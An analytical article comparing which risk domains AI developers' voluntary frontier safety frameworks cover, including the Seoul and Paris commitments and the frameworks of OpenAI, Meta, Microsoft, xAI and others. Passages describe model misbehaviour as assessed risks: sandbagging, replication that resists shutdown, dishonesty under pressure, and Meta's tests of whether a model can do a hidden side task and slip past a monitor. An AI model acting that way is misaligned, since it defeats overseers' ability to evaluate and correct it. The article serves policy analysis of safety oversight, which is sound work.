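# How AI developers choose which risks their safety commitments cover

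## Where developers get to choose, and what a selection effect is

A voluntary AI safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to take precautions that no law requires. Sometimes many companies sign the same promise, usually at a government's invitation, and sometimes a company writes its own. Since September 2023, developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have been publishing policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models. Companies give these policies different titles, but the usual generic name is "frontier safety framework".

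Safety commitments differ in who decides what they cover. With a fixed list, the drafters name the risks and every signatory must address all of them. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does this for four risks. With a menu-style commitment, each signatory chooses which risks, controls or measures to cover. Drafters can also create a choice without listing options, by leaving a key word undefined for each signatory to define. The choice matters because a company can keep every promise in its framework without ever having looked at a risk that the framework leaves out.

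### The Seoul commitments and the Paris Call

The best-known menu of this kind is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

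The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories must publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" and assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before deployment. They must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They must also describe how mitigations will keep risks below the thresholds and what they will do if a model exceeds them, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying it. The remaining paragraphs cover internal responsibilities, public transparency, and explaining how outsiders take part, if they do.

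The commitments impose substantial duties but do not list the risks they cover. They define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "severe". Governments may have a say on thresholds "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. A threshold can rest on a model's capabilities, on risk estimates, on safeguards or on the deployment context, so long as someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. The closest thing to an outside constraint is that thresholds should align with international agreements the company's home government has joined. For a company in a country that has joined the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, this seems to point towards those two domains, but the commitments do not say so explicitly. Companies may also change their approach later if they publish the change and their reasons for it.

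Even on the day they signed, the signatories did not all have the same risks in mind. In the UK government's announcement, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, welcomed the industry's growing attention to "the most pressing concerns", among which he named misinformation, data security and bias. Beth Barnes of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spoke of red lines beyond which development would endanger public safety, and the text of the commitments fits both readings.

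President Emmanuel Macron hosted another declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies and remained open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies. It included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom for the first time and no longer included Sakana AI.

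The signatories cited the Seoul commitments as groundwork but approached risk differently. They agreed to establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management, with a particular focus on dangerous misuse, including cyber attacks and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, and on autonomy and misalignment, including loss of control. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. The signatories did not set a level of any of these risks that all would treat as too high. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that there were no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

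Some of the Paris duties are firmly worded, such as the commitments to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training and internal use. But developers commit to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so governments with such standards could still impose limits. For now, a Seoul signatory must set limits but chooses which risks they cover, while Paris signatories share a short list of risks with no common limit on any of them.

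### Where choice enters

A company first decides whether to sign. Meta declined the EU code of practice, while OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic signed it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Neither Google nor Meta had signed the Paris Call when Stanciuc reported on it. Signing does not guarantee that a company will keep its commitments. After the additions, the Seoul commitments had twenty signatories, whose frameworks were due by the French summit of February 2025. In December of that year, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework, all of them signatories, which leaves eight without one. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best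 on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the learned parameters that someone would need to copy a model.

When a commitment has several parts, a company may sign only some of them. The EU code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission lists xAI as a signatory of only the safety and security chapter.

Then the company draws up its list of risk domains. A risk domain is a kind of harm or dangerous capability that a developer assesses as one unit, such as cyber offence or biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, an account by an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework. The model should add to the danger that existing tools pose, the harm should be severe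 and large in scale, there should be a credible path to the harm, and the harm should happen quickly or be hard to reverse. Developers must use their own judgement to decide whether a risk has these features. It is often unclear how a company got from such criteria to its list. Google DeepMind attributes its selection to "early research" into which areas were most likely to lead to severe harm, but the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no formal method for choosing the domains in Google DeepMind's framework.

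A domain can be on a developer's list without carrying any required safeguards. METR found capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards, in nine of the twelve frameworks. OpenAI separates "tracked categories", which have thresholds and required safeguards, from "research categories", which have neither. In the version that the Future of Life Institute reviewed, biological and chemical capabilities were in the tracked group, and nuclear and radiological capabilities were in the research group. The number of weapons domains OpenAI covers therefore depends on whether research categories count.

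Finally, the Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI, which they define as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this definition exempts a company whose best model trails the leaders by a few months. A model could even fall out of scope once a rival's model overtakes it. Probably no one intended this, but each company applies the definition itself.

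Outsiders can see some of these decisions more easily than others. Anyone can look up who signed, but a developer may leave no public record of deciding that a model falls short of the frontier and so needs no assessment.

### Measuring coverage

To compare lists of risks one needs a measure. Coverage is the share of risk domains on a stated reference list that a document commits the developer to assess:

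coverage = (domains on the reference list that the developer commits to assess) ÷ (all domains on the reference list)

The share of risks that a framework covers depends heavily on the list of risks it is measured against. According to METR's summary, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework has three domains: CBRN weapons proliferation, offensive cyber operations, and automated AI research and development. One possible reference list is the three domains on which the Frontier Model Forum sees consensus emerging, namely CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The Forum counts the automation of AI research under autonomous behaviour, so Amazon matches all three.

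The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the evidence with an advisory panel from over thirty countries and international organisations. It has a longer list of eight risks: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, reliability, loss of control, labour market impacts, and risks to human autonomy. Amazon's safety commitments clearly cover two of these.

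| Reference list | Domains on the list | Domains Amazon matches | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 3 | CBRN, cyber, autonomous behaviour | 3/3 = 100% |
| Bengio and colleagues | 8 | Cyber, biological and chemical | 2/8 = 25% |

Even the 25% depends on a judgment. A generous reader might argue that automated AI research is a route to loss of control, which would raise the score to three in eight. The longer list is also incomplete, because the 2026 report has a narrower scope than its predecessor, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Adding those four lowers Amazon's coverage to two in twelve, about 17%, with no change to its framework.

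The choice of list can even reverse the order of two companies, as it does for Cohere and Amazon. According to METR's summary, Cohere's framework addresses malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. It covers at most one of the three risks on the Forum's list, because it includes malware. On the list of eight, it could be credited with cyberattacks, criminal content and arguably reliability, which would put it ahead of Amazon's framework, which covers two.

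So a coverage figure means little without the reference list of risks behind it, and the Seoul commitments do not include one. A low figure is not necessarily a fault, because it is hard to see what a capability threshold for labour market impacts would look like, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers address a broader range of risks in separate company policies. The measure also gives every domain the same weight, so a pandemic weapon counts as much as insecure code.

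### A gap and a selection effect

Meta's framework, as METR summarises it, covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks but has no domain for autonomous behaviour. Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind all have a comparable domain.

A selection effect is a systematic difference between the risks covered and the risks that exist, caused by who chooses and why. Suppose twelve companies each crossed one domain at random off a list of eight. Each domain would be missing from one or two frameworks on average, and the industry as a whole would very likely still examine all eight. If a selection effect led all twelve to cross off the same domain, no company would examine it under a framework, and adding a thirteenth company that chose in the same way would not help.

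There are signs that the same omissions recur across developers. Bengio and colleagues observe in their 2026 report that existing frameworks concentrate on a subset of risk domains, and that unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery receive less emphasis as a result. But recurrence alone does not prove a selection effect. Twelve companies might omit a risk because it does not belong in this kind of document, in which case an independent drafter would omit it too. It would be stronger evidence of a selection effect if the risk were included when someone other than the developer drew up the list. Even then, nobody can directly observe all the risks that exist, so a developer's list has to be compared with a reference list, whose compiler also chose what to include.

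### Not listed, not tested, not mitigated

Critics and defenders of the frameworks often talk past each other because "the company does not cover this risk" can describe three different situations.

A risk is not listed when the framework contains no commitment to assess it. The company may have excluded the risk deliberately or never thought of it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They worked from predefined categories, with no obvious way to add a risk outside them.

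A risk is untested if nobody has measured whether the model in question poses it. A developer can list a risk in its policy well before testing for it. Magic, a developer of coding models, named four threat models in its policy and promised to develop detailed evaluations for them before deploying frontier coding models. A test that finds nothing does not rule out a risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that red teams, the groups that search a system for weaknesses, can miss important classes of risk, particularly when their access or resources are limited.

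A risk is unmitigated if it has no adequate safeguard, even if companies list it and test for it. For example, several companies, including xAI and Naver, list loss of control as a risk, but Stelling and colleagues judged mitigations for it "vastly underdeveloped" and found that companies mostly described open research directions instead.

A developer can have any combination of the three. For example, it may filter out intimate imagery under its ordinary usage policy without listing it in the framework. The safeguard then exists, but there is no public threshold and no promise to stop if the safeguard fails. Stelling and colleagues caution that they scored documents, and that a company's practice may be better or worse than its text. Coverage is narrower still, because it counts only commitments to assess risks. A framework can reach 100% on a list that includes loss of control even if its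 developer has neither a working test for that risk nor a safeguard against it.

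## Twelve company safety frameworks compared

Counting the risks that companies include is a simple way to check whether they leave out the same ones. In its December 2025 comparison, METR lists the threat models, or routes to severe harm, that each of the twelve published frameworks covers. The table below sorts these threat models into six domains and leaves out child sexual exploitation and insecure code, which only Cohere lists.

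| Company | Biological weapons | Cyber offence | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation | Discrimination | Domains added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | Yes | Under study | Yes | – | – | – | Next section |
| Cohere | – | Malware only | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Next section |
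| Magic | "Potentially" | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | **Loss of control** |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | **Loss of control, manipulation** |
| Naver | As an example | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Next section |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | **Manipulation** |
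| **Total, December 2025** | **11** | **10** | **6** | **4** | **2** | **2** | |

The loss of control column includes what Google DeepMind calls misalignment and what Magic calls autonomous replication. The totals are as of December 2025, and several companies have revised their frameworks since. Anthropic's, for example, has gone from version 2.2 to version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. A framework with a dash in the last column may still have changed.

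Some entries are borderline. Magic names biological weapons only as a "potential" threat model, and Naver, the South Korean internet company, gives "biochemical weaponization" as an example of misuse. Anthropic's version 2.2 lists cyber operations as a capability to investigate, without a threshold. A strict count gives nine frameworks each for biological weapons and cyber offence, while a generous count gives eleven for cyber offence, because Cohere covers malware. The biological column also doesn't show that nine companies cover chemical weapons but only six cover nuclear and radiological ones.

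Most of the gaps are in harmful manipulation. Stelling and colleagues' study of the same twelve frameworks uses a reference list of four domains, which are cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control (including automated AI research). Counting partial matches, such as Cohere's inclusion of malware, the companies cover 32 of the 48 possible entries, or 67%. Of the 16 gaps, ten are in manipulation, four in loss of control, and one each in cyber offence and CBRN. If companies had omitted domains at random, each domain would have about four gaps.

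These are not twelve independent decisions, however. Amazon thanks METR in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* for feedback during drafting, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, helped write the framework of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Companies that share advisers and read each other's documents may end up with similar lists of risks even if their motives differ.

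### One domain, several thresholds

Two companies with the same entry in the table may have promised quite different things. For example, a model could cross OpenAI's threshold for automated AI research, as quoted by METR, long before it reached Amazon's. OpenAI requires safeguards when a model helps as much as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024. Anthropic's version 2.2 set its threshold at a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Amazon's threshold is a model that replaces human researchers and fully automates the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks.

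The frameworks also differ in which cyber risks they cover. G42's covers automated attacks that could cause critical damage. Meta's has always included large-scale fraud as well, such as "pig butchering", in which scammers build a relationship with a victim over weeks before taking their money. The version of xAI's framework that METR reviewed listed cyber weapons but had no cyber threshold. Outside assessors had found xAI's models weaker than a human professional at chaining exploits, so the company relied on its general policy of refusing harmful requests.

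The loss of control entries are even less detailed. To deploy a model, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI planned to add further thresholds, but a company could meet this one without testing whether a model can evade oversight or resist being shut down. Google DeepMind described two levels of ability at which a model might undermine human control, but called them illustrative and gave no criteria for how much risk it would accept.

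### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues also assessed how well companies justify their lists. They wrote a checklist for each of their 65 criteria and used it to give every company a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The criteria carry different weights within four dimensions (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance), but the dimensions count equally. Anthropic's scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49% average to 34%, the highest total of any company. The median was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest total, 8%.

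The choice of domains falls under risk identification, where the median score was 16%. Scores ranged from 7% for Cohere, Microsoft and Naver to 32% for OpenAI. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four domains, and most do not explain why they chose them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying which risks they exclude. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither explained why the excluded risks do not meet those criteria.

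OpenAI's score for covering the known risks looks too generous. It scored 63% and Google DeepMind 43%, although Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four domains on the study's list. OpenAI gained from dividing autonomy into finer parts, such as long-range autonomy and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Stelling and colleagues describe these parts as tracked, but in the OpenAI text that METR reproduces they are research categories, risks that OpenAI has promised to study but not to limit.

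No company scored above 10% on looking for unknown risks. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a process designed to find unknown risks. Companies did slightly better on a related criterion, spotting new risks after deployment. Meta scored 50% there for its periodic workshops with experts, and 75% for having a way to add new risks to its assessments. Nine companies scored 10% or less on each of these.

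The scores are based on what the frameworks say, and companies can fall short of that in practice. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The scores also reflect whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company can earn credit for a threshold that is set too high to catch anything. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and finished their assessment before version 3 appeared in February 2026. The benchmark is deliberately demanding because it comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods.

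G42 came third with 24%, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to its framework. Advisers recommend the practices they value, so a good score from the same organisation partly reflects agreement with SaferAI's views. The ranking also depends on what the assessor examines. Stelling and colleagues and another assessment, AI Lab Watch, both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but they gave Meta 21% and 5% respectively. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments.

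None of these totals measures how many risks a company covers. G42 lists two domains and outranks Google DeepMind, which lists five.

### Cohere and risks with little evidence behind them

Cohere is unusual in having ruled out particular risks in writing. Stelling and colleagues report that it excludes nuclear and radiological risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication. Cohere argues that studies of whether such capabilities will arise and cause real harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", and that many lack clear threat models or developed empirical methods because the field is so new.

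This is a fair description of the research. Google DeepMind calls its own approach to misalignment exploratory, and Meta wrote as late as April 2026 that threat modelling for loss of control was still at an early stage. The disagreement is over what a company should do about a severe risk whose probability nobody can yet estimate. Cohere ranks harms by likelihood and severity, and Stelling and colleagues gave it their top score, 75%, for the clarity of that procedure. But the procedure needs an estimate of likelihood. Malware and discriminatory decisions already occur, so there is evidence for estimating how likely they are, but a risk without a track record is left out, however severe it might be.

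That is a serious weakness in a document meant partly to prepare for capabilities that do not exist yet. The stated reason also fits some omissions better than others. Biological weapons are missing from METR's list for Cohere too, yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the research organisation RAND have all published assessments of that risk. One way to measure it is a trial that compares how far novices get with and without a model's help.

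Other companies take a middle course by naming some risks without setting a test or a limit for them. OpenAI does this with its research categories, and Anthropic listed cyber operations for investigation in version 2.2, saying that it could not yet specify a threshold or the safeguards. Naming a risk at least tells outsiders that the company should be looking into it, and they can later ask what it found, although Cohere could reply that this changes little without a test or a limit.

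### NVIDIA and discrimination

NVIDIA's framework lists "unlawful discrimination at-scale" alongside cyber offence, CBRN and persuasion. Of the twelve companies, only NVIDIA and Cohere list discrimination. METR observes that both emphasise risks specific to particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophe.

NVIDIA's formula for risk helps to explain how a less dramatic harm can qualify:

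risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Suppose, for illustration, that each factor is scored from 1 to 5 and that two harms both score 3 for observability. A frequent harm of moderate severity scores 5 × 2 × 3 = 30, and a rare but very grave one also scores 2 × 5 × 3 = 30. A company that first asks whether an outcome would be catastrophic would never consider the frequent harm. Stelling and colleagues call the formula sophisticated but found no apparent link between it and any detailed scenario of how harm would occur.

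The best argument for leaving discrimination out comes from Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Microsoft considers bias heavily dependent on where and how someone uses a model, and on laws and norms that differ between jurisdictions. It therefore handles bias in its general AI governance programme and tells customers about the remaining risks, which they will probably need to evaluate and reduce themselves. Amazon likewise leaves other risks to a responsible-AI programme with eight dimensions. This approach makes sense for a hiring tool, where the employer knows the job and the applicable law. It is less convincing when thousands of products run on one model and inherit the same bias, because no single customer can see the combined effect. NVIDIA's qualifier "at-scale" seems aimed at such cases.

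Including discrimination has had little effect, though. METR found no capability thresholds in NVIDIA's or Cohere's framework and no conditions under which either company would halt a deployment, although NVIDIA does have conditions for halting development. Discrimination therefore appears only in the frameworks where listing a risk has the weakest consequences. A company with firm thresholds might reasonably hesitate to add a harm if it cannot say where the threshold should be.

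### Meta and the four tests for inclusion

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, first published in February 2025, had one of the shortest lists, covering only cyber, chemical and biological outcomes. Meta left automated AI research off this list but considered it when testing for other dangerous abilities, because it could strengthen them. This is a defensible way to handle a capability that causes harm indirectly. Amazon is also concerned about automated research mainly because it could speed up the development of models with dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities, but gives it its own domain and threshold.

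Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier document in April 2026, sets out four tests that a risk must pass:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome as described with existing tools and without general-purpose AI.
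- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the impact immediately, or could do nothing feasible to prevent or repair it.

A risk has to pass all four tests, so the criteria are narrow. Discrimination would probably fail the third, since employers and lenders could discriminate on a large scale long before general-purpose AI. The fourth excludes harm that builds up slowly and is partly repairable. Meta concedes that some catastrophic harms will fail for such reasons, and says it deals with them through other safety processes.

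Loss of control qualified for coverage in 2026 because Meta changed what it was trying to measure. Meta considered it unrealistic to list every catastrophe an uncontrollable system might cause, so it looked for safeguards that would have to fail first. It settled on two outcomes that a company can test for. People might lose the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment or to monitor its behaviour during operation. For example, Meta checks whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without doing its main task noticeably worse. If it can, Meta tests whether the model can also get past a monitoring system undetected.

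This is a useful answer to Cohere's objection. Meta made a risk with no mature threat model measurable by asking which controls it depended on, instead of how the scenario would end. The solution is partial, however. Meta leaves both the gradual loss of human oversight, as staff come to depend on AI and their own skills fade, and the escape of a model from its developer's systems in a section on emerging risks that need more research.

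Nuclear and radiological weapons are in the same section, along with AI control of physical systems such as drone swarms. Meta gives a more specific reason here than Cohere does. It argues that the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, and that expert information, which a model could supply, matters less. Outsiders can check that claim against what is known about weapons programmes. The argument does not obviously extend to radiological devices, about which Meta says only that the field is new.

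Meta also changed the consequences of being on the list. Under the old version, a model met the high or critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Now a model generally meets the threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to one, which is a stricter rule. But Meta softened the required responses. At the critical level, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". Development or deployment may proceed once Meta has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

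Meta presented the new version as more rigorous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits it with more detail on risk identification, but counts Meta among four companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Both judgments can be right, because the framework covers more risks than before, but Meta also has more ways to continue when it finds one.

### Other lists that grew in 2026

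Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) originally tracked three domains: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft said it would act on the "highest-priority" risks among those it was studying. In February 2026 it added loss of control and harmful manipulation, bringing the total to five. Microsoft's change log describes the revision as an update following the EU code of practice and the new laws in New York and California.

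Microsoft has not yet developed its two new domains, loss of control and manipulation, as fully as the older ones. It defines four levels of risk for CBRN, cyber operations and autonomy, and a model at one of the top two needs further review and mitigation before deployment. It has no levels for the new domains and says only that it is researching how to evaluate models for these risks and how much risk to accept. In practice, the new domains resemble OpenAI's research categories, although Microsoft calls them "tracked".

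Microsoft also now names the methods it uses to look for new risks, including open-ended red-teaming, horizon scanning and incident monitoring. In the 2025 version, it said only that it was studying a range of possible risks. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks before this change, so their finding that no company commits to looking for new risk domains may no longer apply to Microsoft.

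xAI moved in two steps. At the end of December 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with California's law, still had its two broad categories of malicious use and loss of control. By June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) named offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation as separate domains, and cited the EU code as the source of its list.

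These three revisions raise the number of frameworks that cover loss of control from four to six and the number that cover manipulation from two to four, with the other nine frameworks counted as they stood in December 2025. The number that cover discrimination stays at two. Microsoft and xAI both added manipulation, and both cite the EU code, which requires signatories to assess that risk. Meta, which declined to sign the code, added loss of control but not manipulation. Three companies are too few to settle anything, but we would expect this pattern if manipulation had been missing because developers wrote their own lists.

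### Signatories without a framework

Six of the eight Seoul signatories without a framework had published nothing of the kind when METR compiled its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

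At least two of the six had still not delivered by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June, found that Zhipu (now Z.ai) had no published framework sixteen months after the deadline. The Institute gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks and told it to publish a full one. It gave Z.ai a D-, which it attributed largely to China's regulatory environment. It did not grade the other four companies.

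The Institute also found no published framework at Alibaba or DeepSeek. Unlike Z.ai and Mistral, neither company had signed the Seoul commitments, so neither had broken a promise by not publishing one. None of the four has a published framework that tells readers which severe risks it assesses.

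## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed their lists of risks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first three frontier safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024. All three have since rewritten their frameworks and changed their lists of risks in different ways. The table compares two versions of each list. "Yes" means the company set a threshold for the domain. "Research", "under study" and "exploratory" mean it named the domain without setting a firm threshold, and a dash means it did not name the domain.

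| Domain | OpenAI, Dec 2023 | OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Sept 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Biological only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Research | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under study | – |
| Manipulation | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
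| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Research | Yes | Exploratory | – | Yes |

In 2023 OpenAI put automated AI research and loss of control in a single category, model autonomy, so that category appears under both in the table. Biological weapons and automated AI research are the only domains with a threshold in every column. At least one company dropped or demoted each of the other four domains.

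### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, had four tracked risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, and could deploy it only if no rating was above medium once safeguards were in place.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new group of research categories, and split up the model autonomy category. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities is a distinct and possibly irremediable risk with its own evaluations. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication,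 also parts of the old category, became research categories because OpenAI considered their threat models too immature. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Autonomous replication is the ability to survive, self-copy and resist shutdown.

OpenAI also added sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards as research categories. Version 2 therefore names eight areas, up from four in the beta, but only three have thresholds. OpenAI presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

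OpenAI now requires a risk to pass five tests before it becomes a tracked category. It explains its treatment of persuasion and nuclear weapons in a paragraph each, but does not say which tests each risk passes or fails. Most of the judgments in the last two columns below are therefore interpretations of OpenAI's definitions.

| Test | What it requires | Persuasion | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
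| Plausible | OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | Probably passes | Passes, though materials are a major obstacle |
| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Doubtful | Fails outside classified work |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Fails, according to OpenAI | Passes |
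| Net new | Nobody could cause the outcome at that scale or cost, or with those actors, using the tools of 2021 | Arguable | Arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can remedy it | Doubtful | Passes |

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework, published two months earlier, partly informed these criteria. Four of the five closely match Meta's tests, and OpenAI added the fifth, measurability.

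### Persuasion and the definition of severe harm

OpenAI leaves persuasion off its list because of the test for severity. It writes that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI defines severe harm by casualties and financial loss. If a government used a model to swing a close election abroad, most people would call that severe, but it need not kill or injure anyone, and nobody could reliably estimate the financial loss. To get persuasion onto the list, someone would have to show that such a campaign could lead to a war or an economic collapse.

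Persuasion could pass OpenAI's net-new test even though propaganda is old, because OpenAI considers whether the outcome was previously possible at the same scale, for the same cost and by the same actor. A small group that could hold a million individually tailored conversations would have a capability that nobody had in 2021. Measuring the risk is harder. Researchers can test whether a chatbot shifts opinions in an experiment, but that doesn't show whether it could cause thousands of deaths.

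OpenAI also argues that many of the problems around AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. It points to its work on standards for tracing the origin of content and its support for state laws on the subject. It also bans the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigates influence operations. These are real safeguards, but a risk can need both a public response and a limit inside the company. For example, OpenAI promises to contribute to public policy on pandemic preparedness and cyber defence, but it still tracks biological and cyber capabilities.

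The simplest explanation for OpenAI's removal of persuasion is that the company adopted a stricter definition of what the framework was for, and persuasion fell outside it. OpenAI did not report any finding that models were poor persuaders, and it cited no incident or law. When it released its deep research agent in February 2025, it rated the system medium for persuasion, one step below the level that would have blocked deployment. Closeness to that limit doesn't seem to explain the removal, because the agent received the same rating in the other three categories and OpenAI kept cybersecurity. The stricter definition doesn't explain why OpenAI chose to exclude political harm.

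Competition more clearly influenced another part of version 2, which says OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause affects what OpenAI must do about the risks on its list, but not which risks are listed.

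### Nuclear weapons and what a research category changes

Nuclear weapons easily pass the severity test, but OpenAI no longer tracks them. It says that building one requires fissile material, specialised equipment and a great deal of expertise, much of it classified. It also says that legal controls on information and equipment prevent anyone from studying the subject fully outside a classified setting.

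These two reasons are in some tension, because the first implies that a model adds little to the danger, while the second implies that OpenAI cannot find out how much it adds. The point about fissile material, which Meta also makes, is the stronger of the two, but as in Meta's case, it does not obviously cover radiological devices. OpenAI says only that nuclear risks are likely to be much more severe, so it will study those first. Oddly, the measurability test also means that a risk can lose its threshold because the company lacks the means to test for it. This is a milder form of Cohere's objection to immature science.

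The move changes what OpenAI commits to do. For a tracked category, OpenAI tests every model that the framework covers before deployment, and it publishes the results for major releases. A model at the high threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the critical threshold also needs them during development. For a research category, OpenAI promises to work on threat models and measurement and to share summaries "where feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that oversees the framework, reviews the findings and may recommend changes. A worrying result about nuclear weapons has no automatic consequence, though OpenAI lists heightened safeguards, in consultation with the US government, as a "potential response".

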